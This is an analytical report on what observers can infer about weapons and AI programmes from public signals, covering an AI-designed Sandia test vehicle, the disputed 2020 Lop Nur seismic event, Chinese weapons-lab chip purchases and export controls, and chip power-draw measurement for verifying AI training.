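| January 2025 | Los Alamos announces that it will install OpenAI models on Venado | A press release |
| October 2025 | Design work begins | Probably nothing; the supercomputers were already running |
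| November 2025 | President Trump launches the Genesis Mission | A published executive order |
| January 2026 | The team prints a first prototype in carbon-fibre composite | Nothing outside the building |
| February 2026 | The Albuquerque printing centre opens | A new building; delivery of an eight-ton printer |
| By March 2026 | The team finishes building and testing several vehicles | Very little, as long as the work stays indoors |
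| April 2026 | Williams presents NNSA's budget request | Public testimony |
| May 2026 | The team drops two small vehicles in Utah | A balloon, a falling object, radio signals, a recovery crew |
| 24 June 2026 | NNSA announces the vehicle | Photographs, dimensions, claims |

The earliest sign was also one of the least specific. About nine months before anyone started designing the cone, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models would run on Venado for national security research. A careful reader would have learned that AI was coming to weapons work, but not what the laboratories would make with it.

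Supercomputer time would have been a poor indicator. Venado and El Capitan serve many projects, so a few months of design runs would be hard to separate from their other work. An outsider would have to identify the specific workload, and even then would find only a simulation of heat and stress, which civilian aircraft designers also run.

Printing capacity was easier to see, but it was not new. The Kansas City campus, known as KCNSC, has publicly described printing and machining the outer shells of other test vehicles for Los Alamos. Its purchases of metal powder and printers would suggest only that it makes rocket parts or test vehicles, which was already well known.

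Hiring would probably have revealed even less. The method is appealing partly because it needs fewer expert designers, and NNSA is always short of specialists, so a few more advertisements for AI engineers would not stand out. The industry team at Los Alamos was a better sign. Its members were there before the design could begin, and an observer who could identify them could have guessed that the laboratory was preparing to use a commercial model on classified problems.

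The clearest statement of purpose was in public budget documents. In April, after Sandia's five months of work had ended, Williams asked Congress for $499 million for "Rapid and Advanced Capabilities" and said that NNSA would use Genesis to speed up weapons designs.

Outside observers could first have seen the vehicle itself during the drops in May, about seven months after the design work started and five weeks before the announcement. A weapon would still have had to go into production, but an observer who relied on flight tests would have missed the entire design stage and the first prototypes.

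Seeing the object would not have been enough to identify it. *Aires Tide Designed with AI, Supercomputers, and 3D Printing*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, drew on NNSA's announcement but still wrongly suggested that the cone was a hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that manoeuvres at very high speed. An analyst with a blurred image of something falling from a balloon could easily make the same mistake, or take it for a scientific payload.

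Cheap test vehicles may eventually produce more evidence, because Sandia wants to use them to fly more often. But a balloon drop that Sandia schedules itself attracts less attention than a missile launch. Turner's team is also considering printing vehicles at the test range, which would eliminate shipments from the factory.

### How far one vehicle can be trusted as evidence

Aires Tide is good evidence that a well-equipped laboratory can design and build an instrumented metal body in months. Sandia calls it a concept demonstrator not meant for production. It contains no plutonium or high explosive, nobody has to certify that it will explode, and it doesn't have to stay reliable through decades of storage.

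A single project also isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed to its speed. AI shortened the design work, nested printing shortened the manufacture, and the project, as a prominent demonstration, probably got more attention and faster decisions than ordinary work does. Nobody built a second vehicle by the old method for comparison.

Even if the gain is real, it applies to only part of a weapons programme. Suppose a new warhead takes ten years and the programme spends two of them waiting for a test vehicle. Cutting those two years to five months would reduce the total to about eight years and five months, still well above Williams's five. Most test vehicles probably delay a programme by less than two years, because engineers work on them alongside other parts. The 2027 budget request also includes $4.9 billion for producing plutonium cores, which faster flight tests would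 not speed up.

Williams's team aims to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028. Even if these are only demonstrations, they would be much stronger evidence about weapons than a test cone. But if the team succeeds, observers should be cautious about crediting AI. NNSA produced the first B61-13 bomb almost a year early in 2025, which Williams attributed in the May speech to managers telling their staff to accept more risk.

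## The disputed Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. The test allegedly took place at or near Lop Nur, the site in north-western China where the country held its acknowledged tests until 1996. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded a faint tremor from that area that day, but independent seismologists cannot tell what caused it. China denies the charge.

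The small explosions that would help a nuclear power check its simulation codes are close to the limit of what the world's monitoring stations can detect, and too small for them to identify reliably.

### The accusation

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "China conducted one such yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020." He spoke the day after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the American delegation circulated his remarks as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He gave no yield for the June 2020 test, but said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. He also accused China's army of muffling explosions to hide them from seismometers because it knew the explosions broke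 China's commitments.

A seismometer cannot record a planned yield or an army's reasons for secrecy. Any firm evidence for those claims would have to come from other intelligence, which the United States has not published.

The United States suspected China of testing before it made the accusation. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) notes that in August 2019 the State Department reported that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but did not allege a violation. The department's June 2020 report, quoted in The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, cited excavation at Lop Nur, possible preparations to run the site year-round, and blocked data from monitoring stations in China.

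Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details on 17 February at an event in Washington. According to the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026), he put the explosion at 09:18 GMT and its magnitude at 2.75, as recorded at station PS23 in Makanchi, Kazakhstan. He said it was very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion, and that it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, in which many charges go off in sequence.

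### How the monitoring system works

PS23 belongs to the International Monitoring System, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs from Vienna to check compliance with the 1996 test-ban treaty. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, including China and the United States. The CTBTO has built most of the system anyway. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) lists 307 working facilities out of a planned 337.

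The system uses four kinds of station:

| Station | What it measures | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | Underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans, which travels thousands of kilometres | Underwater explosions |
| Infrasound | Air-pressure waves too low for people to hear | Explosions in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and at some stations gases, in samples of air | Showing that an explosion was nuclear |

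Radionuclides are the most conclusive evidence of a nuclear test, since chemical explosions also shake the ground. But a station can detect them only if radioactive material escapes and the wind carries it there. Floyd reported no such detection for June 2020.

At a seismic station, software has to pick a signal out of constant background noise. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes the standard method, which compares the average signal in a short window with the average in a longer one:

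$$R = \frac{\text{short-term average}}{\text{long-term average}}$$

When *R* passes a set threshold, the software registers a detection. A low threshold catches fainter events but also more noise. Many stations reduce the noise by combining signals from an array of sensors. This can improve sensitivity by a factor of up to the square root of the number of sensors, so sixteen sensors are at best four times as sensitive as one. Computers at the data centre in Vienna then look for events that would explain the detections at different stations, and analysts review the results.

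The system was designed to detect underground nuclear explosions above one kiloton, according to *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from SWP, a German foreign policy institute. Floyd said it can now detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima explosion, and that it had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

The stations can detect much smaller events in some places, particularly near old test sites. Analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier events at the same spot, which Kitov says lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. Liang cites two specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who thought in 2020 that such comparisons might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less. But a detectable signal may contain too little information for analysts to identify its source.

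### What the tremor shows

Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 measured between magnitude 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake education group. Each whole step on the magnitude scale means ten times as much ground motion. The weakest of those tests therefore shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event:

$$10^{4.9-2.75} \approx 140$$

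New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* reports that Yeaw said the data suggested a nuclear explosion of 10 tons. That is a fiftieth of the smallest explosion the monitoring system can reliably identify. The estimate assumes the explosion was not muffled, and if it was, the real yield was larger.

Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes partly by the kinds of wave they produce. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, independently detected the 09:18 signal and found strong compressional waves in it.

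This supports the American account, but earthquakes send out waves unevenly, and a single station may lie in a direction where the shear waves are weak. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, was similarly cautious in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), saying that the signal was weak, only one station had recorded it, and a natural event was still possible. NORSAR concluded two days later that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

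The CTBTO's position was similar. On 6 February, replying to reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes, Floyd said that the system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. After Yeaw gave the exact time, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, but the first could be misread to mean that the stations had recorded nothing at all.

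The second event complicates the American account, since Yeaw spoke of a single explosion. SWP considers the pair further reason for suspicion, because an underground cavity can collapse shortly after an explosion inside it. Richard Stone's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (Science, 2026) gave the same explanation but added that ordinary earthquakes also come in close pairs.

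Floyd's published coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart. If they were accurate, the second event could not have been the collapse of a cavity left by the first. But NORSAR warned that nobody could locate the signal precisely, so the coordinates probably aren't accurate enough to rule out a collapse. The same uncertainty weakens any claim that the tremor came from beneath the test site.

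SWP goes further than the seismologists and argues that the size of the explosion points to a nuclear test. But its estimate is large only because it assumes that China muffled the explosion. Without that assumption, the estimate returns to 10 tons, or about 5 tons of conventional explosive, and the size is much weaker evidence of a nuclear test.

Researchers who searched public records before Yeaw gave the time found no evidence of a test. NPR (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist at Middlebury College, saw no sign of an explosive test in the public seismic data. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) found only a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away, 80 minutes after the disputed signal. It also compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant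 change. China could have tested in another part of the site, or the test could have left nothing visible from above.

Kitov reprocessed the monitoring system's data for a large area around the site from 21 to 23 June 2020 and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, so he attributed them mainly to open-pit mining and other industry. At about ten a day, such events add considerably to what an analyst has to examine. Kitov had only the date of the disputed signal, not its time of 09:18, so his study does not settle what it was. The official catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

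Larger seismic events are easier to identify as earthquakes or explosions. Many stations recorded a magnitude 4.8 tremor close to Lop Nur on 27 February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the tremor's waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

### China's denial and the American reply

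China's ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, did not directly address the allegation when DiNanno made it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. He complained instead that Washington was exaggerating a Chinese nuclear threat. On 11 February the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing pretexts to resume its own tests.

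The same day, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement as evidence in China's favour (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). This was fair at the time, but the statement became much weaker evidence six days later, when Floyd confirmed the two small events. Failing to detect a test in the hundreds of tonnes does little to rule out an explosion of ten tonnes.

Yeaw replied at the Hudson Institute that he had examined the data himself and challenged China to "come forward and come clean". He repeated the charge at the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, according to AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026).

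Lin's point about motive deserves some weight. DiNanno presented the alleged test while explaining President Trump's October 2025 testing order, and an American government that wants to test benefits from evidence that other countries are already testing. But China has done little to make its denial easier to check. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, and SWP reports that China and Russia declined.

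The test-ban treaty provides ways to investigate disputed events, but only once it is in force. Even then, the two governments might disagree about what they had found. The United States holds that the treaty forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Lewis told NPR that China and Russia may think it permits very small ones.

### Why small tests make poor indicators

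China has good reason to want more test data. It has acknowledged 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and its instruments were cruder. SWP suggests that China could use new tests to develop smaller warheads as well as to check its simulation codes.

Better simulation lets designers use each experiment to answer a narrower question, which often requires only a small explosion, or none. The American subcritical experiments are the extreme case. SWP counts 34 of them since 1992 and compares the fission energy each releases to about a tenth of a milligram of TNT, which no distant seismometer could detect. If China did test in 2020, the yield was somewhere between those of these experiments and the large explosions of the 1990s.

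Confirming that a small nuclear explosion occurred would not establish its purpose. Rodgers and Bermudez list four possible explanations: making warheads safer against accidents, improving their design, learning how to detect other countries' hidden tests, or a safety experiment that went wrong. An American safety test in December 1957 unexpectedly produced a yield equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. An analyst trying to determine whether China is developing a new warhead would need different evidence for each explanation.

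The public accusation came more than five and a half years after the tremor, whose cause is still disputed. American officials may have reached their conclusion much sooner, but they have not said when. If the tremor was a test, other governments relying on public evidence still had no usable warning by the end of 2025.

Old recordings can become more useful as methods improve. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* reports that on 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled explosions. The agency will use the data to check its models and refine its detection algorithms. Machine learning has already made it easier to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group guesses that this is one reason the 2020 event resurfaced. However, analysts lack recordings of the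 2020 event from other directions, and better algorithms cannot supply them.

### Missiles still have to fly

Long-range missiles and hypersonic vehicles are much harder to test unnoticed, because satellites can detect the heat of a launch and radars can follow the flight. Simulation can reduce the number of flight tests but has not removed the need for them, because no wind tunnel reproduces a whole hypersonic flight.

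On 9 January 2014 China launched a hypersonic glide vehicle on a rocket. American journalists reported the flight within days. The Pentagon and China's defence ministry both confirmed it, though the ministry described it as scientific research aimed at no particular country. China paraded the DF-17, a missile that carries such a vehicle, in October 2019, and the Pentagon says it entered service in 2020, about six years after the first publicly known flight.

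Flight tests also let outsiders follow a programme they already know about. In his Geneva speech, DiNanno said Russia had successfully tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo in the previous few months. Moscow had announced both weapons in 2018.

But, as with Aires Tide, the first flight comes only after much of the design work. It also reveals more about the missile than about the warhead it will carry. A country could put a new warhead on a missile it has flown for years, and observers might see nothing unusual in the launches.

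## Computers bought for China's nuclear weapons laboratory

Weapons designers who don't explode their designs depend on computer simulation, so their laboratories need computers. China's most important nuclear weapons institute is the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Sichuan province, whose physicists helped develop the country's first hydrogen bomb. The United States put the academy on an export blacklist in 1997. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, Lin and Strumpf (2023) found that the academy had still bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years.

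These purchases are good evidence about a weapons laboratory, but they gave outsiders almost no warning. The academy's work was already well known, and the chips were on general sale.

### How the journalists found the purchases

Lin and Strumpf read the academy's procurement documents, including tenders, or invitations to bid. In a November 2020 tender, the academy sought computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, including four V100s, a high-end model for analysing large amounts of data. Small Chinese companies filled most of the academy's orders. Many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of how liquids and gases flow. Aircraft and ship designers use the same methods as people who model nuclear explosions.

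The journalists also found at least 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear specialists thought at least seven of those could help to maintain a nuclear arsenal. Six concerned laser fusion, which American laboratories also use to check their weapons codes. One of the six named its hardware, an Intel Core i7 processor and an Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, which are parts for a desktop computer.

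Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who reviewed the papers, said insight into nuclear weapons was a primary reason for such fusion research. But fusion is also a possible source of energy, so a paper on it doesn't prove what a particular calculation was for.

The export ban failed because resellers still supplied the chips. Versions of them were for sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and in 2021 Chinese buyers bought more than a third of the $556 billion of chips sold worldwide. Nvidia said no company could track where every personal computer ends up. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, called the restrictions "insanely difficult to enforce" for sales abroad. In June 2020 the department had added ten of the academy's subsidiaries and 17 of its aliases to the blacklist, but the listing works only if sellers ask who the buyer is and get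 an honest answer.

A search like this one finds only orders that the academy advertised in a recognisable way. None of the chips in the documents had been released in the previous two years. Perhaps the academy couldn't get newer ones, or perhaps it bought them through a shell company and left no public tender. Both the papers and the tenders are available as evidence only as long as the academy chooses to publish them.

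The November 2020 tender was more than two years old when the Journal reported on it. An intelligence analyst could have read it as soon as it was published, but would have learned only that a known weapons laboratory wanted to buy fairly ordinary computers.

### The computer limits of the 1990s

The blacklist restricts a buyer, but for decades the United States also restricted the computers themselves, requiring a licence to export any above a set speed. Officials justified these limits largely by pointing to nuclear weapons designers' need for fast computers. A licence could require round-the-clock surveillance of the computer, or software that let auditors review what it had run.

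*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, describes how quickly the limits became outdated. The government gave up controlling the first wave of personal computers in January 1985. In 1988 it proposed to define a supercomputer as any machine that reached 160 million calculations a second, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics asked the visiting President Clinton to lift the limits because her company's desktop workstations now exceeded them.

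The table compares the limits with the Cray-1. From 1991 the government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a unit close enough to the old one for a rough comparison. The 1996 figures come from GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), and the 2004 figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

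| Year | Limit or computer | Speed, in millions of operations a second | Equivalent in Cray-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | First arrangement between the United States and Japan | 100 | 0.6 |
| 1988 | Proposed American definition of a supercomputer | 160 | 1 |
| 1991 | Revised arrangement with Japan | 195 | 1.2 |
| 1994 | Next revision | 1,500 | 9 |
| 1996 | Limit for military buyers in Russia and China | 2,000 | 13 |
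| 1996 | Limit for civilian buyers in Russia and China | 7,000 | 44 |
| 2004 | Most new desktop computers | 6,000–12,000 | 38–75 |

By 2006 the countries that coordinate controls on military and dual-use exports had adopted a new measure based on teraflops, or trillions of calculations a second. One teraflop is equal to 6,250 Cray-1s:

$$\frac{10^{12}}{1.6 \times 10^{8}} = 6{,}250$$

El Capitan, the largest computer in the American nuclear weapons programme, is as fast as about 11 billion of them.

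### How much computing a weapon needs

Goodman and colleagues argued that a speed limit makes sense only if important military problems need fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to use them, and governments can control who gets them. The lowest sensible limit is therefore the speed below which computers spread regardless of what governments do. The highest is the speed at which the next important military use begins, since a higher limit would let buyers get the machines they need for it.

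In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower figure, or floor, at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. Small, cheap machines that manufacturers sold in large numbers through many dealers were already beyond control at that level. Even when a manufacturer knew where a big computer was, it was hard to stop the owner from adding processors later. The first group of weapons research tasks above the floor began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses began at about 10,000. They expected the floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the starting points of both groups.

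Most nuclear weapons design already needed less computing power than the floor. The widespread belief that it took enormous computing power "is not and never was true", they wrote. The designers of the first bombs used mechanical calculators. By 1995 a personal computer could handle a basic design, and a workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run fairly good simulations.

More advanced weapons needed at least 1,500 MTOPS and data from nuclear tests. Without the data, no computer then available was likely to be enough. Countries needed the most powerful machines to maintain confidence in an existing arsenal without testing it. So Goodman and colleagues thought controls could slow countries that already had nuclear weapons, but would make no fundamental difference to whether new countries acquired them.

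It was hard to find out the least computing each project could have managed with, because scientists nearly always want more than they have. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-MTOPS mainframe, but its senior computing specialists estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. An outsider who inferred the project's needs from its computer, or its computer from its needs, would have been wrong by a factor of more than 200.

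Some work did need a fast machine. One American submarine project ran a simulation that took 10 to 20 hours on a 21,125-MTOPS Cray, and had to repeat it at least 2,000 times. That took between two and five years of computing time, so a country with a machine a tenth as fast would have needed decades.

The US government raised its limits in January 1996, partly because of this study. It then granted almost 90 per cent fewer licences for supercomputer exports, according to the Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services, and the Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes both obtained American supercomputers.

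The Wisconsin Project's *Helping Others Build the Bomb* (1998) said the forecast was wrong because computers of 7,000 MTOPS were still not commonly available a year after the predicted date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration replied, in effect, by praising the study for a much easier prediction, that computers of over 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The forecast was several years early but right about the direction, since ordinary desktops reached 7,000 MTOPS by 2004.

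Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found that controls could still work, though much less well than before. It had become hard to name a use that was extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and impossible without a computer that governments could control. When the government raised the limits again in July 1999, GAO complained that the government had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

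The same problem arose with AI chips. In October 2022 the United States stopped China from buying the most advanced ones. Lin and Strumpf report that within weeks Nvidia was marketing a replacement for its A100 that had slower data connections and that it could legally sell in China.

### What a computer order reveals about a weapon

Computer orders are a nearly useless indicator that a country is building its first nuclear weapon. According to GAO, the Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that such a country would probably make only rudimentary weapons, and that personal computers were adequate for them. An analyst would therefore have to identify the few relevant machines among millions.

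Computers are more useful to a country that has already tested nuclear weapons. The Energy Department expected fast machines to help China's nuclear programme more than any other it examined, particularly under a ban on testing. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests in May 1998, which gave them data to check simulations against. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that a country with such data can hide its progress by running fewer tests.

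A large computer is stronger evidence of new warhead design in a country with nuclear test data than in one without it, but the evidence is still weak. Designing new warheads, maintaining old ones and forecasting the weather all require similar machines. In April 2021, the United States blacklisted the Chinese company Phytium and six other supercomputing firms and laboratories. University of Colorado Boulder (2021) noted at the time that the same chips can serve a commercial data centre or a military supercomputer.

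A weapons laboratory can also use a large computer that it didn't buy. According to the US government, Chinese researchers used Tianhe-2, a national supercomputer with Intel chips, for calculations related to nuclear explosions. An analyst looking for a purchase by the nuclear weapons laboratory would have missed this use.

The 2020 order was suspicious only because of the buyer's name. If an unknown trading company had placed it, nobody would have had a reason to investigate. Purchases of laboratory goods are similarly hard to interpret in biology, because hospitals use the same supplies as weapon makers.

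### Data centres large enough to see

Training a leading AI model takes far more chips than the academy ordered, and they need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. An outsider can estimate the number of chips *N* from the site's power supply *P* and the power *p* that each chip uses, including its share of the cooling and other equipment:

$$N \approx \frac{P}{p}$$

As a hypothetical example, a site with a 100-megawatt supply could power about 50,000 chips if each accounted for 2 kilowatts. At the same rate, the 109 processors and graphics chips in the academy's November 2020 tender would have used about 0.2 megawatts, too little to stand out in a research institute's electricity bill.

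Satellite pictures can show a large site's halls, cooling equipment and new power lines while it is still being built. Infrared images can show whether it is giving off heat. Building permits and power company records may show the planned electricity supply before there is anything to photograph. For big AI projects, this could provide months of notice or more.

But the estimate can be too high, because developers may ask for more power than they end up using, and a finished hall may be half empty. Permits help only in countries that publish them. None of these sources shows which chips are inside, or whether a company is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. To find that out, an observer would need measurements from much closer to the chips, such as a record of their power draw.

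### Should intelligence agencies count chips?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2026 that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute abroad without the other country's cooperation. To learn where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they are using it, the agencies would combine intercepted communications, human sources, and satellite and infrared images, and would trace AI chips through the supply chain.

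IFP's reason is that governments may one day want an agreement to limit the automation of AI research. Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about, so each side would need to be confident that the other had no large secret ones. Devices for verifying what a data centre is doing are immature, and by IFP's count barely 50 people in the world work on them. If a deal became urgent before the devices were ready, spies would have to do much of the checking.

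The report compares this with the way American intelligence tracks nuclear material in support of international inspectors. The comparison is a little generous, because a secret enrichment plant has few innocent uses, while almost any large data centre has plenty. Chips also pass through resellers, as the academy's did. Still, a reseller can lose track of 49 graphics chips much more easily than 50,000, and running 50,000 requires a power line, so looking for large undeclared sites seems a reasonable job for an intelligence agency.

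It is much harder to judge from compute how far a rival's AI has advanced. This matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* and named by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state seems about to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missiles. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying to gain such a lead.

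Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that the scheme depends on each side seeing the other's progress. States would mainly watch compute, chips and data centres, and he doubts that these predict progress well enough on their own. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. He gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials and had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models.

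If one laboratory has 50,000 chips and another has 10,000 of the same kind but training methods five times as efficient, the two would get about the same result from a month's work. An observer who counted chips would wrongly rank the first far ahead.

A false alarm or a missed advance could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. If analysts instead miss a new model design, the rival gets its lead and deterrence fails without anyone noticing in time.

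Arnold also thinks progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. A government that fears it will see a breakthrough too late has a reason to strike early, and its rival knows this. More spying would not necessarily reduce the tension, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research too. He doesn't reject the scheme, but he wants states to track algorithms, talent and energy as well, and to agree on clear thresholds for action.

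The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, because Arnold himself quotes a suggestion that American intelligence had done only initial research on the company's achievements. Part of the failure was therefore a lack of attention. His main point is still hard to dispute. IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, and it based this on how far Chinese models had trailed the leading ones in the past rather than on a count of their data centres.

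Counting data centres reveals even less about weapons, because a weapons laboratory does not have to train a model. The model that helped design Aires Tide ran on a computer Los Alamos already had, so a foreign government that had mapped every large data centre in the United States would have seen no new data centre when work on the cone began.

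## Identifying a computation from a chip's power draw

Measuring a data centre's electricity use might show what its chips are computing, which counting the chips does not. A chip's current rises and falls as a program moves from one operation to the next, so an observer who records the current in enough detail may be able to tell what kind of program is running without seeing its data.

Most current research on this method is meant to help verify agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI models. Inspectors would use it to check whether a data centre is training a model when its operator says it is doing something else. Detecting weapons work this way is harder.

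### Telling training from other work

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested the method on a single Nvidia H200, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centres use for AI. They clamped a coil that responds to the current's magnetic field around the GPU's power cable, so they did not have to rely on readings from the GPU's own software, which the operator controls. They measured the current about ten million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings, or traces.

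| Class | What the GPU was doing | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting seventeen language models, each by three common methods | 510 |
| Inference | Running the same seventeen models without changing them | 170 |
| Non-AI | Twenty-five other workloads, including sorting, matrix multiplication and sitting idle | 250 |

The language models all had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and anyone can download them. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded every combination of model and task ten times.

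Gargiulo and Kulp then trained a random forest, which classifies data by a vote among many decision trees. It first classified each power trace as AI work or other work, then classified the AI traces as training or inference. It used 30 properties of each trace, mostly how the fluctuations were divided between high and low frequencies. For a harder test, they ran it on language models that were not in its training data, and it was right 97 per cent of the time.

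That figure needs a comparison, because more than half the traces were of training. A program that labelled everything "training" would be right 55 per cent of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also reported a macro-averaged F1 score, which combines two measures for each class:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

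For training, precision is the share of traces labelled "training" that really were training, and recall is the share of real training traces that got the label. The F1 score is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The macro average is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work. The program that always outputs "training" would score only 0.24, because its F1 scores for the other two classes would be zero. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier scored 0.955.

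Training is recognisable because it repeats the same cycle many times. In the forward pass, the model processes some text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors. The optimiser update then changes the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The optimiser update stands out most. Gargiulo and Kulp expect its speed to depend mainly on how fast the GPU can move data in and out of memory, which leaves the arithmetic units with less to do. The current drops briefly, then rises again when the next cycle begins. An observer doesn't need very fast equipment to detect this, because nearly all the useful fluctuations are below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95 per cent.

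The main weakness for weapons detection is that the non-AI workloads were elementary operations run in a loop. A real simulation combines many such operations and might produce quite a different trace. All the traces also came from one GPU.

### What access an observer needs

To repeat this experiment in a working data centre, an inspector would have to reach the power cable of each GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably also need a continuous presence on site, and that the probes would need protection against tampering. The operator would have to agree to this, or a government would have to compel the operator to accept it.

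A meter on the cable that supplies the whole building would be much less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether such a meter could still detect training. When many GPUs train one model together, they all compute at the same time and then exchange results, and their power use falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. This cycle takes roughly a second, so the whole site's power use should rise and fall about once a second.

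In practice the rhythm drifts, because every GPU has to wait for the slowest one, and GPUs slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. A test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 per cent when the rhythm wandered by a few tenths of a cycle per second. Kimpson and his co-authors instead adapted a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a faint, drifting tone. It cuts a five-minute recording into *N* overlapping frames and calculates a score *V*:

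$$V=\frac{1}{N}\max\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_j-\lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

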